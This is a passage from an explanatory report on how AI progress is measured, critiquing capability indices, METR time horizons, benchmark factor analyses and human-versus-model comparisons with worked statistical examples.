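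One of his reasons is that the logistic curve fixes the intervals between scores before any data come in. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same test. In logits, those scores are 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. In percentage points, the gains are 23 and then 15, so progress is slowing. If we count how many tasks a model attempts for each failure, the scores become 2, 3.7 and 8.3, so progress is speeding up. Fitting a logistic curve amounts to choosing logits as the scale.

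Lewis doesn't think the exact choice of curve matters much for the broad picture, since Epoch's values correlate at about 0.97 with the plain ranking of the models. But a ranking is a very poor measure of how fast models improve. If a laboratory released its next big improvement in a hundred small steps instead of all at once, the top rank would go up by a hundred instead of by one.

He is more worried about the benchmarks changing along with the models. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate similar models more sharply. Suppose a model improves from 10 points below a test's difficulty to 10 points above it. With a slope of 0.1, its score rises from 27% to 73%, and with a slope of 0.15, from 18% to 82%. An analyst who assumed a slope of 0.1 for both tests would estimate the second gain at 30 points instead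 of 20, overstating the rate of progress by 50%.

Epoch avoids that mistake by estimating a slope for each benchmark. Lewis argues that this correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, and real benchmarks fit that shape to varying degrees. Many of the new tests also involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are built for. If the mix of tests shifted towards these models' strengths just as the models came out, the index would bend upwards at that date. He grants that the evidence fits another explanation equally well, in which the newer tests separate stronger models from weaker ones more clearly and the fit accounts for this correctly.

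### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the logarithm

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal intervals. Lewis accepts this, but tests what happens if we read those minutes as a measure of capability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two neighbouring versions of one product would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

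This happens on any curve that doubles at regular intervals, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The Opus step is smaller on the 80% horizon, at about 40% of all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but that is still a lot for a version update.

The result is more sensible on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon doubled about 6.2 times from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the second step is about a fifth of the first. Measured in minutes, the second step is nearly one and a half times as large as the first. The ratio of the two steps differs sevenfold between the scales, and we can't tell from METR's data which scale is right.

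Lewis also found that the logarithm of the horizon is almost linear in the raw score, which is the share of METR's tasks that a model passes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points, or roughly 14 of the 228 tasks. By that conversion, Opus 4.6 scores about 8 points higher than Opus 4.5. A chart of raw scores over time would show a fairly steady rise with a bend in 2024, and the exponential curve of time horizons is much the same chart with the vertical axis stretched.

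The exponential is still real, because METR did find that harder tasks take people exponentially longer. Lewis suggests this is a fact about people. A task slightly too hard for someone takes them much longer, and research on how long people take over test questions finds the same pattern. A child who hasn't learned the times tables may need a hundred times as long as an adult to do a multiplication, but we wouldn't normally say the adult is a hundred times better at maths. On this reading, a logarithmic scale is better and models have improved at a fairly steady rate. On the other reading, time is what employers pay for, so doubling the length of task a model can finish is a real doubling. Lewis says the numbers are consistent with both readings.

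The fitted curve can also lower a model's time horizon when the model does better. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon would be about 25% lower. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other modelling choices matter less. Capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%, according to METR (2026).

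### Does agreement between the measures help?

The index and the time horizon use different tasks and methods, and both show a speed-up in 2024. The post *how to game the metr plot* complains that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. One reader responded that the horizon's exponential trend also appears in other datasets.

There is also a mathematical reason to take a sudden speed-up seriously. Smoothly rescaling an index can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't put a corner in it. If the index really switched from one straight line to a steeper one in April 2024, the rate of progress just after the switch would be 90% higher than just before it on any smooth rescaling. Lewis's objection to the curve would then not affect the finding, at least at that date.

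He would answer that the scale itself may change at that point. METR's tasks combine a set of short software actions with a set of longer tasks. The short ones make up roughly the easiest quarter, and the trend in raw scores turns upwards at about 25%, where the models moved from one set to the other. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from there on. There is some reason to expect this, because a long task is a chain of short steps that all have to go right, so small differences in reliability grow. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time.

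So the same flaw could affect both measures, since both started relying on tests suited to reasoning models at about the time those models arrived. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch's report that used a single set of tasks throughout, is also the only one without a speed-up. That fits Lewis's account and Epoch's explanation about training conditions equally well. Epoch also found that several smooth curves predicted later models about as well as the two lines did, so it isn't certain that the pace changed abruptly.

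### Changing the ruler

METR's update of its test shows how much a trend depends on the tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had measured on version 1.0. The table shows five of the results as they stood before March, when a correction to the fitting method changed Opus 4.5's time horizon to its present 293 minutes.

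| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones in the new version. Each new estimate lies inside the old range for that model, so no single change looks alarming. However, Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the old version and 91 times as long on the new one.

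Costa, who also linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro, fitted a line between the two versions for seven models and got a slope of 1.21 on the logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would have left the trend unchanged. At 1.21, each doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, so an eightfold gain (three doublings) becomes about a twelvefold gain for the same models.

This accounts for nearly all of the faster trend that METR found after the update. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on version 1.0. Dividing by 1.21 gives about 137 days, and METR found 131 on version 1.1. For the period since 2024, the same division turns 109 days into 90, and METR found 89. Extending the trend would therefore give quite different dates on the two versions, because a horizon grows about fivefold in a year if it doubles every 165 days and about sevenfold if it doubles every 131.

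The slope is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but that the new set is better anyway.

Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on how the data are combined. Within one version, a constant slope multiplies every rate by the same number, so the ratio between two periods stays the same. This seems to hold here, because the pace since 2024 is about one and a half times the pace since 2023 on both versions. Joining the two versions is riskier. METR's long-run chart uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new ones for later models. Because the new version lowers GPT-4 and raises GPT-5, steady progress would look slow up to GPT-4 and fast after it.

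### Evidence without a benchmark

Measuring progress in money avoids the problem of intervals, because a dollar is the same unit at every level of revenue. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress for this reason. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

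That apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has sped up. The revenue figures will be more informative once Anthropic makes up most of the total and we can see whether it keeps growing at its old rate.

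Evidence from inside AI companies bears more directly on whether progress has sped up, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model put their own gain at about 12 times. Past measured gains were much smaller. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

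Some of the data METR saw at Anthropic could avoid Lewis's objection better than any of the evidence above. It included records of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Measuring this only requires knowing that two models perform equally well, so it doesn't depend on a curve to set the distance between unequal models. As Lewis says, a tenfold gain in efficiency still wouldn't be a tenfold gain in capability, but a change in how fast efficiency improves would be a real change. Outsiders can't check for one, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

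## Do models have a general factor, as people do?

Epoch's index can give each model one number because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and they still disagree about its cause. Researchers have since applied psychologists' methods to benchmark scores, and in most of the datasets they tested, one factor accounts for most of the variation. It is less clear whether that factor is an ability or reflects which models are newer and bigger.

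### Spearman's factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. He proposed that a single trait, general intelligence or g, influenced all their marks, and he developed a method called factor analysis to measure it. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

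The calculation starts from a table with one row per person and one column per test. The analyst rescales every column to the same average and spread, then works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates, where 1 means that one score fixes the other exactly and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it at all. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. That sum is the first component. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component's share of the total variation is

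share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

The first component accounts for 55% of the variation in ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 with one another, but only 10% in ten unrelated tests, because each component then accounts for one test's worth of variation.

Factor analysis models each score as the person's g times a number called the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 and nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the whole set of correlations, and adds further factors if one isn't enough. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Skills* that principal components mix what the tests share with what is peculiar to each, so one erratic test can dominate a component, while factor analysis keeps only the shared part. When all the tests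 correlate strongly, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

### What the analyses of models found

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, treated 1,232 models as the test-takers and exam subjects as the tests. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models anyone can download. Ilić dropped the subjects on which too many models were guessing, which left 22. The average correlation between them was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variation, as the formula above would predict. In each of 100 trials, Ilić drew two separate sets of ten subjects at random and extracted a general factor from each. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average.

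That 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because 19 of the 22 subjects came from MMLU, and two random groups of MMLU subjects are bound to be similar. However, Ilić got 85% again with 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language tests.

Ilić's later version, with the psychologist Gilles Gignac, was more cautious. The first title had used the phrase "general intelligence factor", but the 2024 title left open whether the evidence indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement", where achievement means what a test-taker has learned. Ilić and Gignac cut a list of 3,862 models to 591, mostly by removing near-duplicates, and the general factor's share fell to 66% on 12 benchmarks. According to Kearns, they tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). No statistical model of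 this kind fitted acceptably. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor looked like achievement.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found weaker evidence for a general factor in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They needed three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated with each other at about 0.4 to 0.5, and the largest accounted for only a third of the shared variation. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards of social science, which they attributed to the small sample.

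Epoch AI took a simpler approach and compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories (a later passage on the same page swaps these figures). So a mathematics test predicts how models will rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test does. Some pairs share only five models, though, so their correlations are very rough.

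In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component, which is barely larger than expected from random data, puts positive weight on tests where an agent operates a computer or runs a simulated office, and negative weight on video, vision and very hard mathematics. It is named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

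This analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. That probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are, so the first component's share might be even lower if no scores were missing.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores from 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in answers to individual questions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid office work or tasks that require tools.

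| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Largest factor or component | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variation | 3 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% | 3 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |
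| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not comparable | 8 |

Most of these shares are above the human 40 to 60%, but that doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people, or a purer kind. Correlations between test scores grow with the range of ability among the test-takers, and Ilić's models ranged from a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 180 billion. If psychologists tested toddlers and professors together, one factor would explain nearly all the variation in their scores too.

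### One factor or eight

The counts in the table's last column range from one to eight largely because the analysts used different rules for how many components to keep. An old rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component that accounts for more than one test's worth of variation. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than the matching one from a same-sized table of random numbers. For a table the size of Zhu's, with 96 rows and 12 columns, random numbers produce a first component worth up to about 1.8 tests. Zhu's first component was worth 9.5 tests and the second only 0.9, so Zhu kept one.

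Maimon and colleagues found eight factors using Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variation than a single test, together with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variation. They labelled these factors as skills, such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. But in a table of random numbers with the same 60 rows and 44 columns, the first component would explain as much variation as about three tests, so Kaiser's rule would keep many factors even in pure noise. Maimon and colleagues also defined their skills as uncorrelated with each other, and Ilić points out that rotating factors under that restriction rules out a general factor in advance.

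Either eight skills or one general factor can therefore describe similar data. To test which description works better, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred a structure in which every question draws on a general factor and one specific to its benchmark. The general factor was needed mainly to explain why the benchmarks correlate. A structure with six separate abilities and no general factor predicted held-out answers almost as well.

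### Unrelated skills that rise together

These percentages may partly reflect time, just as the link between children's shoe sizes and reading scores reflects age. Suppose that chess and translating poetry have nothing in common, that developers work on both every year, and that four models come out each year. The table gives each model's chess score, then its translation score.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
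|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18, 18 | 18, 22 | 22, 18 | 22, 22 |
| 2024 | 48, 48 | 48, 52 | 52, 48 | 52, 52 |
| 2025 | 78, 78 | 78, 82 | 82, 78 | 82, 82 |

Within any one year, the correlation between chess and translation scores is exactly zero, because the models that are better at chess are no better at translation. Across all twelve models, the correlation is 0.99, and the first component accounts for more than 99% of the variation. An analyst who didn't know the models' dates would conclude that they have a nearly perfect general factor. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the factor disappears.

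Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate highly with one another. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put those in roughly the same order. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 could much more easily produce a different ranking from other tests.

If one ability drove both skills and developers raised it every year, subtracting the yearly average would also remove most of the evidence for that ability. Zhu makes this point about release dates, since newer models have better data and methods and the trend therefore includes real progress. After the subtraction, the scores can show only whether models that are ahead of their contemporaries on one test are also ahead on the others.

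### What is left after the date and the size

Some of the general factor remains after removing the time trend. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. This result comes from only 19 models. The straight line also doesn't remove all of the trend. Krakauer reports that scores rose faster from mid-2024, and any bend that the five benchmarks share would still look like a general factor.

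Zhu found a similar drop on 12 benchmarks with 96 model configurations (the same model can appear several times with different settings). The first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With one row per underlying model, the share started at 90% and fell by 24 points. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor after the adjustment for date.

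Another way to account for release dates is to analyse only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer suggests that the general factor splintered when reasoning models arrived, but warns that the last group is too small to confirm it. It is much too small, because random scores for four models would put about 60% of the variation into the first component.

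After removing the general component from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 between what remained, and takes this as another sign of specialised groups beneath the general factor. But removing a component that weights five tests about equally makes the remainders sum to roughly zero, so when one is high the others must be low. The average correlation would therefore be near −0.25 even if the tests had no groups. The individual pairs give better, though still limited, evidence for a reasoning group and a procedural one. MATH, a set of competition problems, stayed positively correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, stayed positively correlated with HumanEval, a set of programming problems (0.53).

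Size matters as much as date, at least for the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose sizes are public. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size. When Kearns included size in the factor model and put the scores on a logit scale, there were instead two factors of similar weight (41% and 36%). Switching to logits without including size gave nearly the same split, so the dominant factor also depended a good deal on the scale used.

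*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also finds that the first component of the leaderboard scores rises clearly with the amount of computation used to train a model, while the best values on the second and third hardly change. Extra computation seems to add less among the newest models. For the 58 configurations with training computation figures, Zhu found that accounting for both computation and release date didn't shrink the first factor any more than accounting for release date alone.

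Shared origins among models are the hardest thing to control for. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so a thousand rows may contain only a few dozen independent cases. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this by treating entries from the same contributor as related, and they also controlled for model size and the type of further training. They still found a general factor, and it rose with size more consistently than any of the benchmark-specific factors. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of by leaderboard position, only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of the top 10% stayed in the top 10%.

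None of these studies controls for shared training text. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping text from the internet, and a model that has learned more of it will answer more questions correctly in both law and chemistry. Measuring this effect would require comparing models trained on different text, but developers rarely publish what they used.

### One ability, or many separate purchases

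Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund work on all the abilities.

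The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word, yet they beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' current spending on training exercises for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would hardly need these exercises if a single ability determined performance in every industry. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because practice in one industry could carry over well to others.

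The results on size don't fit either world neatly. Training a larger model on more text improves law, arithmetic and summarising together, whereas in the contingent world developers would have to work on each separately. But these gains don't require a single ability, since a larger model may simply learn thousands of small skills at the same time.

Further training looks more like improving skills one at a time. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow a chat format were much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The models also differed in other ways, so these results can't show that one kind of training harmed the other skill. If the results reflect a real trade-off, a single ability can't explain it.

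A developer could run a cleaner test by training several copies of one model, each heavily on a different subject, and then measuring every copy on all the subjects. If training on chemistry raised scores in law and programming about as much as in chemistry, that would be strong evidence for one general ability. If each copy improved only in its own subject, the correlations between benchmarks would exist because developers train their models on every subject.

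Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could find a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has seen, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general component. But outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract the most attention, so a collection of famous "unusual" tests would be biased towards failures.

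### Predicting a task from sixteen questions

If one ability governs performance on every task, a few well-chosen questions should be enough to predict a model's score on tasks it hasn't attempted. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with a dataset they call WILD. They used a single testing framework to run 65 models on all 109,564 of its questions, which cover 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks.

They used 55 of the models to estimate how hard each question is and which abilities it draws on. For each of the other ten, a program picked questions one at a time, choosing the most informative one given the answers so far. It then predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks for which it had seen none of that model's answers. On average, the predictions were off by less than seven percentage points after 16 questions and less than six after 128.

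Some of that error is unavoidable. Each task's "true" score comes from 128 questions, so chance alone could account for up to three or four points. In a separate test, the program predicted a model's score on one task from 16 questions from that same task and still missed by about 5.5 points. So 16 questions about other subjects are nearly as informative as 16 on the subject itself.

The result shows that models have similar patterns of strengths, but not why. In the invented example of chess and poetry, someone who learned that a new model scored 78 at chess would guess 80 for translation and be off by only two points, though the two skills are unrelated. Prediction works in both of Epoch's worlds as long as the new model comes from the same kind of developer, with the same habits, as the old ones. Only testing a model trained in an unusual way could distinguish the two worlds.

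The tasks were also new only to the model being tested. The program relied on the other 55 models' answers to gauge how hard the tasks were, so it couldn't have predicted scores on a benchmark that no model had taken. The main analysis left out reasoning models, though a small separate check included one. Krumdick and colleagues warn that the tasks are short and have clear answers. Long projects may depend on abilities that these tasks don't test.

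One dimension provided most of the accuracy here, but more dimensions helped. When the program asked few questions, a version with a single ability per model was about as accurate as one with several. With 128 questions, the version with several abilities was more accurate on every task. Zhu got a comparable result by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. On the economic benchmarks, a plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

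The economic benchmarks therefore don't measure a separate ability in Zhu's data, or at least not one large enough to detect among 96 configurations. A company can predict which model will be best at office work almost as well from one general score as from a few scores.

### Why the factor in models is not human g

Even in people, finding a general factor doesn't settle what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical g, which is just the first component of scores on a set of tests, from the psychological g, a real capacity in the mind that makes the scores correlate. Almost nobody disputes the statistical g. It also appears in mice, where Ilić cites a share of about 35% of the variance, and in primates, where a study of 62 species found 47%.

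The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind consists of 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test uses 600 of them at random. Any two tests share about 360 processes, so their scores correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for about 64% of the variation, more than in most human data, even though this mind has no general ability. Other psychologists have proposed that abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history. Either account could apply to models.

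Models also differ from the people who take intelligence tests. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age who grew up separately, whereas developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones. They release new models every few months, know which benchmarks the announcements will include, and can train for them.

A factor also describes only how test-takers differ. If no model can do something, every model gets the same score, and the test adds nothing to the analysis. Ilić removed the subjects on which many models were guessing, and saturated benchmarks, where models score near the maximum, drop out of the analysis for the same reason. A general factor can therefore be very strong among models that all lack some ability that every person has.

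Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as the standard measure of fluid intelligence. The test-taker finds the rule in a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. The ten models were all recent, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. Some may also have misread the pictures rather than misjudged the rule. The combined score on all three tests did correlate with the ordinary benchmarks (0.86).

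People and models also had difficulty with different things. On Raven's matrices, people averaged 81% with pictures and about 44% with the patterns written as strings of characters. Models generally did better with the text. A second test involved searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. People lost points because they forgot where they had looked, and they scored close to perfectly once they could see their past moves. The models had the full list of past moves from the start, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version.

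Haznitrama and colleagues then ranked the test conditions from easy to hard for each test-taker. The rankings for any two people typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) agreed with the human rankings about as closely, but the other eight models showed no agreement with people or tended to struggle where people did well. Only 11 people took the tests, and nine took the text version of the matrices, so the human figures are rough. But if models and people find different tasks hard, the same total score can reflect quite different abilities.

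## People and models on the same axes

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and most models struggle with different tasks, so it is unclear whether both can be measured on one scale. Epoch's index contains only models, so we can't tell from a value of 150 whether a model does better than a college student or a professor. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a policy research group, tried twice in 2026 to make that comparison possible by entering groups of people in the table as if they were models.

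### One axis

The first study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, used Ho and colleagues' method and original scale. The lab's fit puts GPT-5 at 2.81 on that scale. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into groups, and estimated each group's capability from its few scores.

| Group | Capability | Main scores behind it |
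|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH Level 5 40% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% |

By this measure, the best models passed domain experts in 2025 and are forecast to pass top performers around October 2027. The measure shares the faults of the individual human baselines behind it, some of which are thin. The two human scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, come from one computer science student and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. The 2027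 forecast depends on the medallist and the top player on GeoBench, and its confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the level of top performers.

The lab got this sensible order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, because people find them easy and models have found them hard. With all 38 included, average adults ranked as more capable than domain experts.

People can outperform a recent model on one test and do worse than a much older one on another. Average adults score 77% on ARC-AGI. On the curve that Epoch AI fits to that test, this corresponds to an index value of about 151, just above GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. On MMLU, online workers did worse than GPT-3, a model from 2020. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to about 164 and would put them above Claude Fable 5. Yet people with PhD-level training do worse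 than blind guessing on GPQA Diamond questions outside their field.

No single capability value can fit a person who beats a model on puzzles and loses to it on GPQA. Every curve in the index rises with capability, so the index must predict that the more capable of two test-takers will score higher on every benchmark.

Missing scores made the problem worse, because average adults had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and experts had mostly taken hard ones. When the lab filled some gaps by giving generalists and experts 100% wherever average adults had scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average adults. Testing more people would probably fix the order among people, but it wouldn't fix the reversal between people and models, which appears in the scores we already have.

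Dropping the eight benchmarks hides the reversal, but it also drops tests on which people did well. The lab says its crossing dates apply only to technical and scientific tests.

### Four axes

In its second study, from about September 2026, the lab kept all the benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Psychometricians call this a multidimensional item response model. In its usual form, with a floor for guessing, the formula is

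expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

where the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's are how much each ability counts on that benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the chance floor. None of the a's can be negative, so being better at something never lowers a score.

Suppose a puzzle test depends only on the first ability and a four-option exam only on the second, both with a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 0. A person has abilities of 1 and −1, and a model has −1 and 1. The formula predicts 88% for the person and 12% for the model on the puzzles, and 34% for the person and 91% for the model on the exam. A single ability axis can't produce this reversal in who scores higher.

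The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Many real tasks don't work this way. For example, a brilliant physicist will fail a physics question they can't read. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The fit doesn't come with names for its axes. The lab named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

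| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a set of visual physics puzzles | above average adults, close to skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, and WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects | about level with skilled generalists |
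| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | below people, but not properly tested |

The last row is mostly an artefact, because the eight benchmarks that most purely define the axis were already close to saturation by mid-2024 and nobody has run them on a leading model since.

### Six per cent of a table

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. It had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from about six scores. With so little data, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well. The lab ran the calculation about ten times from scratch, and without further assumptions the runs split between two sets of axes.

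The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The second nudges the estimate for each new model in a family, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, above the one before, by more if the gap between releases is longer. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes. But this means the lab assumed that generalists rank below experts, and also assumed part of the progress it shows for models with few scores.

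Four of the ten runs still placed people differently. On the agentic axis, they put the human groups 2.7 units lower on average, about eight times the standard deviation of 0.33 below which the lab counts a model as well measured. In the other six runs, models have just drawn level with skilled generalists and will pass committees of experts by mid-2027, while in these four, models will soon have passed every human group. The four runs also put the best models below average adults on fluid intelligence, where the other six put them above. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, and the six-to-four split doesn't make the majority result 60% likely, because a run can get stuck near its starting point.

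The human groups also changed between the studies. The Olympiad medallist counted as a top performer in the first study and a domain expert in the second. The 89.8% score on MMLU represented domain experts in the first study and the best high-school students in the second.

### Which results hold up

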